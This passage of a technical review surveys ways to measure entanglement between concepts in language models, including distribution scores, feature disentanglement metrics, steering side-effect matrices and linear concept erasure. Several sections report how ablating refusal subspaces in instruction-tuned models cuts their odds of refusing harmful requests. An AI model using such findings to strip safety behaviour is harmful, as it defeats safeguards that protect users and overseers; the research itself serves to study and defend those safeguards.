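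In Llama-3-8B, removing the two components lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67. The remaining overlap is not due to those components, and it is far above the 0.0005 expected by chance. It could still reflect parts of the decision that the components missed, or features of the prompts such as shared wording. After the same removal, the average overlap was 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B.

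Researchers must choose how many components to remove, and removing more doesn't always lower the score. In Llama-3-8B, removing one, two, three or four components gave overlaps of 0.59, 0.67, 0.68 and 0.63. The overlap can rise because each removal changes the leading directions, and the new ones may be more alike than those they replace. The number removed has a larger effect on how well overlap predicts the side effects of ablation. The correlation between the two fell from 0.54 with one component removed to 0.02 with four.

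Residualisation helps show whether a model represents two kinds of request similarly apart from the decision. It is less suitable for predicting what an ablation will damage, because ablating one behaviour could affect another through a shared decision component. Sharma and colleagues ablated the original subspaces, which included the decision component. A developer would therefore want the score both with and without residualisation.

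### Comparing samples from two domains

Knowledge of biology is harder to reduce to a direction or a few paired prompts. Researchers instead run the model on samples from two domains, such as biology and everything else, and compare the two clouds of activations. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced such a score for the forget set *S* and the retain set *R* in unlearning. They call it the Entanglement Score, but later work calls it the Variance Entanglement Score (VES):

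VES = (variance within *R* + variance within *S*) / ½(|*μ_R* − *μ*|² + |*μ_S* − *μ*|²)

Here *μ_R* and *μ_S* are the mean activations of the two sets, and *μ* is the mean over both sets together. The variance within a set is the average squared distance from its mean. A high score means the sets are spread out compared with the distance between them.

In one dimension, let *R* be {0, 2} and *S* be {4, 6}. Their means are 1 and 5, and each set has a variance of 1, so the numerator is 2. The overall mean is 3, which is 2 away from each set's mean, so the denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4. The score is 2/4 = 0.5. If *S* is {1, 3} instead, the means are 1 and 2 and the overall mean is 1.5. The numerator is still 2, but the denominator is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so the score rises to 8.

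VES uses only the means and the total spread, so it can miss a clear separation. Suppose the sets {0, 2} and {4, 6} have 100 more dimensions, in each of which both sets have the same mean and a variance of 1. The numerator grows to 202 and the score to 50.5, but the first dimension still separates the sets perfectly. The score also depends on the relative size of the sets. If the retain set is much larger than the forget set, the overall mean lies almost on the retain mean. Compared with sets of equal size, this nearly doubles the denominator and nearly halves the score, even if each set's mean and spread stay the same.

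Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole distributions. It starts from a kernel, a function *k* that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−|*x* − *y*|²/2*σ*²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width *σ*. The squared score is:

MMD² = average *k* within *R* + average *k* within *S* − 2 × average *k* between *R* and *S*

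MMD² is 0 if the distributions are the same, and higher values mean that the sets are less entangled. For {0, 2} and {4, 6}, with *σ* = 1 and each point also compared with itself, the average similarity is 0.568 within each set and 0.034 between them, so MMD² is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.034 = 1.07. For {0, 2} and {1, 3}, the average similarity within each set is the same, but the average between them is 0.458, so MMD² is 0.22.

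The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match another. In one dimension, sorting two sets of equal size and pairing their points in order minimizes the average squared distance. For example, this average is 16 between {0, 2} and {4, 6}, but 1 between {0, 2} and {1, 3}. The best matching is hard to estimate reliably in many dimensions, so the sliced version projects both clouds onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional squared distances.

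The three scores can disagree about sets with the same mean, such as {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}:

| Sets | VES | MMD² (*σ* = 1) | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} and {4, 6} | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} | infinite | 0.93 | 4 |

The last pair is as entangled as possible under VES, because the distance between the means is 0, but under MMD it is nearly as separate as the first pair.

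MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance also have weaknesses. Widening the kernel from *σ* = 1 to *σ* = 10 lowers MMD² for the first pair from 1.07 to 0.15, and a kernel that is too narrow can make MMD insensitive to entanglement. Zhao and colleagues used MMD to check their score, VES, on image classifiers, choosing forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, VES rose fourfold from the low set to the high one, but MMD fell by less than 0.1%. All three MMD values were close to 0.0189. A kernel so narrow that each image counts as similar only to itself would give almost exactly this value. The average similarity would be 1/3,000 within the forget set, 1/42,000 within the retain set and 0 between them, and the square root of 1/3,000 + 1/42,000 is 0.0189. The CIFAR-100 values therefore probably reflect the sizes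 of the sets more than their entanglement. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, MMD was more informative, falling from 0.052 to 0.028 as VES rose fivefold.

Sliced Wasserstein distance dilutes differences confined to a few directions. If two clouds of points in 1,024 dimensions are identical except for a shift of 4 units, the squared distance between them along a random direction averages 16/1,024, or about 0.016.

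None of these scores can be compared directly across different pairs of domains. On CIFAR-10, the forget set that Zhao and colleagues classed as highly entangled had a VES of about 1,600, while on CIFAR-100 the medium set scored about 2,800. The images and the networks both differed, so the higher score doesn't show that the medium set was more entangled. The same problem arises with text in a single model. A retain set that covers history, sport and music is more spread out than one that covers only history, and this alone can raise VES for biology, even if biology is equally far from the means of the two retain sets.

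Wybitul and colleagues therefore compared each pair of domains only with itself across models. For each of up to 1,024 sampled texts, they averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens and scaled the result to length 1 so that differences in overall activation size wouldn't affect the scores. They reported the logarithm of the ratio of each score to its value in a baseline model. If VES falls from 8 to 4 for one pair and from 100 to 50 for another, both changes are log(½) = −0.69. The log ratio measures how much each pair has separated, but not which pair is more entangled. By all three scores, their training method had separated biology from other subjects, which makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one formula.

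A comparison of domains also reflects other differences between the texts, such as style. If a developer samples biology from research papers and everything else from news articles, the clouds may separate because the writing styles differ, even if the model uses the same directions for dangerous biology and ordinary medicine. Taking both samples from the same kind of source, as Wybitul and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would be safer.

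### Scoring features against labelled concepts

The remaining scores test whether each concept has a feature of its own. They are computed from a list of features, such as neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and examples labeled for several concepts. Researchers originally developed these scores for artificial data, where the true factors behind each example are known.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each concept with a different feature, choosing the pairs with the highest total correlation, and averages the correlations. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for methods that try to recover such factors, defines it for *D* concepts as:

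MCC = (1/*D*) Σᵢ |corr(concept *i*, feature *π*(*i*))|

where *π* is the best one-to-one matching. Suppose concept A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two features, and concept B has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with the same two. Pairing A with the second feature and B with the first gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues describe a looser version that takes the best feature for each concept separately. It gives (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8 here and hides the fact that both concepts rely on the same feature.

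Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested these scores on artificial features whose relation to the concepts they had chosen themselves, so any wrong score was the fault of the formula. They found three problems with MCC:

- **Correlated concepts** make mixed features look clean. Suppose one feature is 2A + B and another is A + 2B, where A and B have equal variance. If the concepts are independent, MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC is 0.99, although the features are mixed in the same proportions.
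- **Concepts spread over several features** score badly even if a probe can recover them fully. When Joshi and colleagues spread each concept over more and more features, MCC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.65. The circle that some models use for the days of the week would cause the same trouble.
- **Random features** score above 0, because the best of many chance correlations can be sizeable. With *m* features and *n* examples, the expected score for noise is roughly √(2 ln *m* / *n*). For 4,096 features, this is about 0.24 with 300 examples and 0.04 with 10,000. In one of their tests, with half as many features as examples, noise scored 0.83.

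Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of random features for comparison. Mueller and colleagues reduced the first problem by varying the correlation between concepts only in the sentences used to train their autoencoders.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives several scores instead of one. It adds explicitness and size to an earlier framework that measured disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Size is the number of concepts divided by the number of features. The framework trains a probe to predict each concept from all the features and records how important each feature is to each prediction.

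**Disentanglement** asks whether a feature matters for only one concept. Let *pⱼ* be the share of a feature's importance that goes to concept *j*, with *K* concepts in total. The feature's score is 1 minus the entropy of these shares:

*D* = 1 + Σⱼ *pⱼ* log_K *pⱼ*

A feature's disentanglement score ranges from 0, if it matters equally for all concepts, to 1, if it matters for only one. If a feature has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for two concepts, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so its score is 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53. The overall score averages these scores across features, weighting each feature by its total importance.

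The score depends on how many concepts the researcher lists. If the list grows from two concepts to four, and the same feature is irrelevant to the two new ones, the base of the logarithm changes from 2 to 4. This halves the entropy and raises disentanglement to 0.77.

**Completeness** applies the same formula to each feature's share in predicting one concept, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. The score is 1 if only one feature contributes to the prediction. If 10 of 1,000 features contribute equally, it is 1 − log 10 / log 1,000 = 0.67.

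**Informativeness** is 1 minus the prediction error of the probe, so it shows whether the features contain the concept at all.

**Explicitness** measures how simple a probe can be and still predict the concept well. A researcher trains probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper decision trees, and plots their error. Suppose probes with capacities of 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, on a scale where a constant guess has an error of 1. The area between this curve and its lowest value is 0.15. The researcher divides this by the area under a straight line that falls from 1 to 0 over the same capacities, which is 1 here, and subtracts the result from 1 to get an explicitness of 0.85. The score is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other.

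A representation can score high on informativeness but low on disentanglement. Eastwood and colleagues note that if every feature is an equal mixture of all the concepts, disentanglement is 0, though a linear probe may still recover each concept perfectly. This happens in the earlier example of two directions at right angles, each at 45° to the neurons. Disentanglement is low there because the neurons were chosen as the features, not because of the angle between the concepts.

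The disentanglement score can also be too high. When Joshi and colleagues raised the number of linearly mixed features from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the features were still mixed. Sparse autoencoders have thousands of features, and researchers usually test them on a handful of concepts, so the same effect could inflate their scores.

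Mueller and colleagues found that their autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. A probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving, which is a sign of feature splitting. Despite the high disentanglement, steering with these features had the side effects described earlier.

The table lists what each score measures and what a researcher needs to compute it. Kernels can also measure the dependence between activations and a labelled concept, which is mainly useful for checking concept erasure.

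| Score | Sense of entanglement | If more entangled | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Representational: a shared direction. Probe directions can add statistical association | Further from 0 | Labels or paired prompts for each concept |
| Causal inner product | Representational: a shared direction, with freely varying concepts at right angles | Further from 0 | Word pairs for each concept and the model's output vectors |
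| Subspace overlap | Representational: a shared subspace | Higher | Paired prompts for each behaviour |
| Residualised overlap | Representational: a shared subspace apart from the decision | Higher | Paired prompts and the probabilities of both decisions |
| VES | Representational: domain means that are close compared with the spread | Higher | Samples from both domains |
| MMD | Representational: similar distributions | Lower | Samples from both domains and a kernel width |
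| Sliced Wasserstein distance | Representational: similar distributions | Lower | Samples from both domains |
| MCC | Representational: no separate feature for each concept. Statistical association can hide this | Lower | Labels for every concept on every example |
| Disentanglement | Representational: features that serve several concepts. Statistical association can exaggerate this | Lower | Labels for every concept on every example |
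| Completeness | None directly: one concept spread over several features | Not applicable | Labels for every concept on every example |
| Informativeness and explicitness | None directly: how well and how easily a probe can read a concept | Not applicable | Labels for every concept on every example |

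## Changing one concept and measuring the others

Researchers test for causal entanglement by steering or ablating one concept at a time and measuring the effect on every concept in the set. The results form a side-effect matrix, with a row for each concept they change and a column for each concept they measure.

### Selectivity and independence

Let *Sᵢⱼ* be the change in concept *j* when a researcher steers concept *i*. The entries on the diagonal are the intended effects and the rest are side effects. Mueller and colleagues summarise the matrix with two scores:

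selectivity of *i* = |*Sᵢᵢ*| / (sum of |*Sᵢⱼ*| over the rest of row *i*)

independence of *i* = |*Sᵢᵢ*| / (sum of |*Sⱼᵢ*| over the rest of column *i*)

Selectivity is low if steering a concept changes many others. Independence is low if steering the others changes this one.

Suppose a developer steers a model towards refusal, politeness and brevity in turn, and measures each change in log-odds, where a change of 1 multiplies the odds of the concept being present by about 2.7:

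| Steered concept | Change in refusal | Change in politeness | Change in brevity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Politeness | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Brevity | −4 | −1 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Independence | 3/6 = 0.5 | 2/1.5 = 1.33 | 2/0.5 = 4 | |

The developer can steer refusal with few side effects, but refusal has an independence of only 0.5. Someone who steered the model only to shorten its answers, raising the log-odds of brevity by 2, would also lower those of refusal by 4. Independence may therefore matter as much as selectivity for a safety behaviour.

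A score of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the side effects combined. Neither score has an upper limit, and both depend on which concepts the researcher lists. If steering refusal also moved a fourth concept by 1, the selectivity of refusal would fall from 3 to 1.5. The scores also don't reflect the overall size of the effects. Dividing every entry by 1,000 would leave the scores unchanged, even though steering would then do almost nothing.

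### Steering concepts in artificial sentences

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate sentences labelled for voice (two values), tense (two), sentiment (three) and subject domain (four), with 11 values in total. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, scientific and positive. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. To correlate positive sentiment with science, the researchers included more sentences that combined the two.

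The comparison covered several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). The basic type uses a ReLU, and the Top-K type keeps only the strongest features for each activation. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between two sentences' activations.

Since most features responded to only one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected few side effects. If steering failed, they thought it would be because each concept was spread over several features, so a single one could not move it. They tested this as follows:

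1. For each of the 11 values, they found the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it.
2. They set that feature to five times its highest activation on the training sentences and rebuilt the model's activation. They also added back the part of the original activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that this error would not count as an effect of steering.
3. They used probes at the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value.

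The sums in both scores left out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more scientific necessarily makes it less like news or fantasy. The table gives the average scores:

| SAE type | Correlation in training sentences | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
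| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Steering did move the intended concepts in the right direction, so the prediction was wrong on both counts. The problem was the side effects.

The scores make steering look less selective than a comparison with a single unrelated concept would, because each denominator adds up seven to nine unrelated values. If steering moved every value equally, selectivity would be between 1/9 and 1/7, or 0.11 to 0.14. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the intended value moved about twice as far as a typical unrelated one, and 0.84 means roughly six to eight times as far. Some individual features scored much higher than the average. The highest selectivity was 1.29 and the highest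 independence was 1.67, both with sparse shift autoencoders.

The correlation made no consistent difference. Comparisons between autoencoder types are uncertain because the sparse shift autoencoders worked on the final layer and the others on a middle layer.

Strong steering may also make the probes less reliable. The probes were trained on ordinary activations, and setting a feature to five times its usual maximum could push activations well outside that range. Some of the apparent side effects might therefore be probe errors.

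### Side effects that add up

Side effects could arise because turning up one feature changes what another one does. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately and added their effects on a concept. They then steered both features at once and compared the combined effect with the sum. They call two features disjoint if the combined effect matches the sum.

The features were almost perfectly disjoint. For scientific domain and positive sentiment, the sum of the features' separate effects explained 98% to 100% of the variation (*R²*) in their combined effect, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times a feature's maximum. The low selectivity therefore comes from each feature affecting several concepts by itself, not from interactions between features.

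In the invented example, steering refusal raises politeness by 0.5 and steering brevity lowers it by 1. If the two features are disjoint, steering both lowers politeness by 0.5. The side effects remain but are predictable. Finding that two features do not interact is therefore no evidence that a developer can change one concept without changing the other.

Additivity would let a developer who has measured the effects of 50 features one at a time estimate the effect of any pair without testing all 1,225 pairs. The developer might also be able to cancel an unwanted effect with a second feature, although that feature would have its own side effects. Additivity may fail when steering is strong enough to make the text incoherent, as in the earlier mathematics example where subtracting a concept raised its readout.

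### Features that read a concept and features that write it

The features that detect a concept may not be the ones that control it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect a pattern in the input, from output features, which promote particular tokens in the output.

For each SAE feature, they first list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if the model turned it straight into a prediction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and calculate:

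(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the value calculated the same way without steering. For a highly ranked token, the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in probability.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if predicting the word after "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength led the model to write fluently about a girl's hair.

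Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. This is plausible because a model must process the content of a text before it can predict the next token.

Choosing output features improved steering on AxBench, which rates whether steered text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE scores, which were 0.19 and 0.14 for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The improvement was smaller compared with their own runs without selection. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in the first layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.39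 to 0.47 in the second (a factor of 1.2).

The distinction explains why a good detector may fail to control its own concept, but it explains side effects less well. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. Steering had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. A feature that strongly affects one concept may also strongly affect others, and the output score does not measure those other effects.

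The direction used to read a concept can also differ from the one that writes it when the reading direction is computed as a difference of means. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* compares a concept's vector with its writing vector, the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. In two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the median cosine between these vectors was 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts, about what two unrelated directions would give. For emotions, the cosine averaged 0.06 to 0.09.

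These small differences had large effects on steering. When the researcher steered the larger model with an emotion's vector, the emotion's name was typically among the 20 to 40 tokens whose probability rose most. When the vector was for a technical mathematical concept, the concept's name typically ranked between 16,000th and 29,000th. Results from the many experiments that steer emotions may therefore not carry over to technical subjects such as virology.

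### Changing one fact and preserving the rest

A steering method that does nothing has no side effects, so a good test must also check that the target concept changes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose a researcher has found a feature that seems to represent a city's continent. While Llama-2-7B processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the feature's value with its value in a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". When the researcher makes the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". The replacement value is one the feature takes in ordinary text, unlike the value used when steering at five times a feature's maximum.

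The test has three scores:

- **Cause** is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the other city's value.
- **Isolation** is the share of cases in which the other attributes keep their original values.
- **Disentanglement** is the average of the two.

On questions that the model already answers correctly, an intervention with no effect would have a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1. Its disentanglement score would be about 50%. This makes some of the results look poor:

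| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Distributed alignment search, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Distributed alignment search learns a subspace from interventions, adjusting it until swapping its contents gives the desired answer. Huang and colleagues instead used a probe to choose SAE features. SAEs may have scored low partly because the features that predict an attribute don't necessarily control it. SAEs also lose part of the activation when they rebuild it, which can damage every attribute.

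The improvement in the last row came from changing the training objective, while the language model stayed the same. With the original objective, intervening on the subspace for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Adding a penalty for these side effects made them much smaller. A poor selectivity score can therefore reflect a badly chosen subspace, even if the model contains a better one.

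None of the five methods that learned from labelled examples could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though the best method could separate language from continent. When several methods with different objectives fail, that is stronger evidence that the model entangles the concepts than when only one fails. However, all five methods used only the activation for the last token of the city's name.

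Some side effects of changing a concept are correct. A city's country determines its continent, so a model edited to place Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia. The isolation score still penalises the change of continent. Developers need to decide which changes should follow from the intended one before they count side effects as damage.

### Ablating one kind of refusal

Sharma and colleagues measured a side-effect matrix for refusal, a behaviour that safety training deliberately instils. They tested six instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they ablated the two-dimensional subspace for one kind of request at a time and measured the change in the decision margin, the log-odds of refusing over complying, for every kind of request. A negative change means the model became less likely to refuse.

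The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B at the eighth layer from the output. The selectivity and independence scores apply Mueller and colleagues' formulas to these results:

| Ablated subspace | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual | Against policy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 | 0.30 |
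| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 | 0.27 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 | 0.29 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 | 0.26 |
| Independence | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.67 | |

If ablation affected all five kinds of request equally, every selectivity score would be 0.25. Most actual scores are barely higher. For example, ablating the subspace for deceptive requests reduces refusal of copyright requests almost as much as it reduces refusal of deceptive ones.

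The effects are also asymmetric. Ablating the against-policy subspace lowers the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, which divides the odds of refusing by about 820. Ablating the harmful subspace lowers the margin for against-policy requests by 0.21, which divides the odds by only 1.2. A symmetric measure such as overlap cannot explain this difference.

Within each row, the numbers are similar and have the same sign. The simplest reading is that each ablation shifts a general tendency to refuse, by an amount that depends mainly on which subspace the researchers remove. On that reading, the five columns mostly measure the same behaviour on five topics. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims or opinions. Ablating the subspace for opinions made Gemma-2-9B less sycophantic on every topic. They did not measure whether ablating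 refusal changes sycophancy or vice versa, which would better test whether safety behaviours are entangled.

Ablating random two-dimensional subspaces as a control had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the damage is not simply a result of removing two dimensions. However, a random subspace contains very little of a typical activation, while the learned subspaces lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. A more informative control would ablate subspaces along which activations vary as much as they do along the learned ones.

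Removing more dimensions made the ablation less selective. Removing one dimension changed the target by 2.1 and the other kinds of request by an average of 1.2. Removing two changed them by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three by 4.2 and 5.1. Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which larger features were better at changing the target attribute but worse at preserving the rest. A fair comparison between two methods would therefore adjust their strength until they change the target equally.

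#### Predicting the size of the side effects

Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap shows where side effects can occur, and that the size of these effects also depends on how close the ablated subspace is to the decision subspace. The decision subspace is formed by the two components they removed in residualisation. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, ablating subspaces at a smaller angle to the decision subspace tended to have larger effects, and the strongest effects occurred mainly when overlap was also high.

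The evidence for both predictors is uneven. After the decision components were removed, the correlation between overlap and the size of the side effects was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. In the last two models, overlap explained less than 5% of the variation in side-effect size. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, but Mistral-Small-24B did not follow the pattern.

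These correlations pool data across pairs of requests and across layers. In Llama-3-8B, the later layers with more average overlap also tended to have larger average side effects. Part of the correlation may therefore come from differences between layers, which would not help a developer predict which behaviour an ablation at a given layer will damage.

Ablating a concept subspace does not always have a larger effect when that subspace is closer to the decision subspace. In the Gemma-2-9B results above, the copyright subspace is the closest, at 37°, and ablating it changes the margins by about 3 to 4. Ablating the deceptive subspace, at 75°, changes them by 7 to 8. At the same layer of Mistral-7B, the deceptive subspace is the closest, at 35°, but ablating it changes the margins by at most 0.6, while ablating the sexual subspace, at 56°, changes them by more than 16. In several of the larger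 models, subspaces further from the decision subspace had larger effects. A small angle may be a reason to test an ablation more carefully, but a large angle is weak evidence that the ablation will have little effect on the margins.

### Predicting side effects from the distance between concepts

*Stories in Space* tested a different predictor, the distance between concepts in the model's own judgements. After each sentence of a short story, Llama-3.1-8B rated from 0 to 10 how well a concept such as sadness applied to the story so far. The concepts were six emotions, six genres and six arbitrary ones. The paper placed the moments in the stories on a low-dimensional map, so that those with similar ratings lay close together, and located each concept at the average position of the moments when its ratings were highest.

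They then steered each concept and collected new ratings. The ratings of nearby concepts tended to move together. The correlation between distance and the effect of steering was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. On the map, happiness and surprise formed one cluster and the other four emotions formed a second. On average, steering an emotion in one cluster had no effect on the ratings for emotions in the other.

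Distance therefore explained about 42% of the variation for emotions and 18% for genres. These figures may overstate how well distance predicts side effects. The reported *p*-value for genres, 0.01, is consistent with a calculation using 36 pairs, which would include each of the six concepts paired with itself. With only the 30 pairs of different concepts, the same correlation would give about 0.02. The self-pairs have a distance of zero and large intended effects, so including them would strengthen the correlation.

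The distances also come from ratings, so they partly reflect statistical association. If sad stories in the sample are often angry too, sadness and anger will be close together on the map. But the distances closely matched those on a map built from activations, with a correlation of 0.92. Associations in the text may have shaped the model's representations during training. If so, a developer could use ratings of ordinary text as an easy first warning of side effects.

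The arbitrary concepts were harder to steer, and steering them had larger side effects, which the clusters no longer confined. The method may therefore work best when concepts belong to a familiar, well-structured group, as emotions do. Steering with difference-of-means directions had smaller side effects than steering with probe directions, but it could not move the intended concept as far.

Distance also cannot represent the many relations between concepts that hold in only one direction. For example, every group in mathematics is a monoid, but not every monoid is a group. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* tested whether difference-of-means vectors capture such relations, using 97 mathematical structures. Vectors for closely related structures were more alike, but they did not indicate which structure included the other. Depending on the model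 and layer, they gave the right order for 54% to 59% of pairs, not clearly better than chance.

The models' activations did contain this information. Given a true statement such as "*x* is a group" and a false one in which *x* belonged only to the broader category, a linear probe scored the true one higher about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger. A developer who relies on concept vectors could therefore miss a one-way relation that the model represents well.

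Simple word statistics from the same texts captured the distances between structures as well as the concept vectors did. If the same holds in biology, the vectors for vaccine research and pathogen research might be close mainly because texts about them use the same words. The distance would then be weak evidence of whether the model needs the same knowledge for both.

### Changes in a readout and changes in the text

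A side-effect matrix is only as informative as the measurements in its columns. Mueller and colleagues used probes, Sharma and colleagues used the probabilities of two fixed answers, and *Stories in Space* used the model's ratings. None of these directly measures what a user would notice in ordinary text.

The mathematics experiment shows that a concept's readout can rise with little detectable change in the text. Inserting one sentence about a concept into a passage, without naming the concept, raised its readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and another language model acting as a judge usually detected the difference. Steering raised the readout more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no difference. Steering did make the concept's name somewhat more common in texts on a closely related subject, from 0.51 to 0.73 occurrences per 100 words in the smaller model.

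A large entry in a matrix of probe readouts may therefore correspond to little or no change in behaviour. The matrix can also miss real effects, because it covers only the concepts that researchers chose to measure. Mueller and colleagues probed for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, so they could not have detected a loss of chemistry knowledge. Their artificial sentences also lack most of the variation in real text, where a feature for one concept may affect others in many more ways.

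Scoring the text a steered model writes avoids the first problem, but it takes more compute, and even the long list of behaviours Ong and colleagues tested covers only a small part of what a model can do. A developer might therefore use probes to screen for many possible side effects, then check the largest ones, and any that would be dangerous, in generated text.

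## Linear concept erasure and what it removes along with the concept

Concept erasure aims to prevent any probe of a given kind from reading the concept, which is a stricter goal than steering has. For linear probes, researchers have proved when an eraser achieves this, and the same mathematics lets them calculate how much of a correlated concept the eraser also removes.

For example, a developer might try to reduce sycophancy by erasing the concept of whether the user believes a claim, but the model would still have to represent whether the claim is true. If users believe true claims more often than false ones, the two concepts are statistically associated.

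### From one projection to many

The simplest erasure method is to train a linear probe for the concept and ablate the probe's direction. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that this is not enough because a new probe trained on the changed activations can often still predict the concept better than chance.

Suppose two-dimensional activations have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, and the mean activations with and without the concept differ by (2, 1). Dividing each coordinate of this difference by its variance gives the direction of the best linear probe, (0.5, 1). Ablating that direction shrinks the mean difference to (1.2, −0.6), which is still 60% of its original length, so a second probe can still detect the concept.

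*Null It Out* therefore repeats the two steps in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a probe is the set of directions at right angles to it, so changes along those directions don't affect its output. If *P₀* to *Pₘ* are the projections from successive rounds, the eraser is their product, *Pₘ* … *P₁P₀*. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension. In the example, the second round removes the only dimension left, along with all the remaining information in the activations.

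Real activations have more dimensions, but INLP removes them quickly. When *LEACE* (2023) used INLP to erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions. A probe could still predict part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure for a signal of correctness in five language models. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. RLACE, which searches for the single most damaging direction to remove, lowered it to between 0.48 and 0.51, even though INLP had removed many directions.

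For a yes-or-no concept, the difference of means is such a direction. Projecting out (2, 1) in the example makes the two means equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word embeddings from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did.

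### Why equal means are enough

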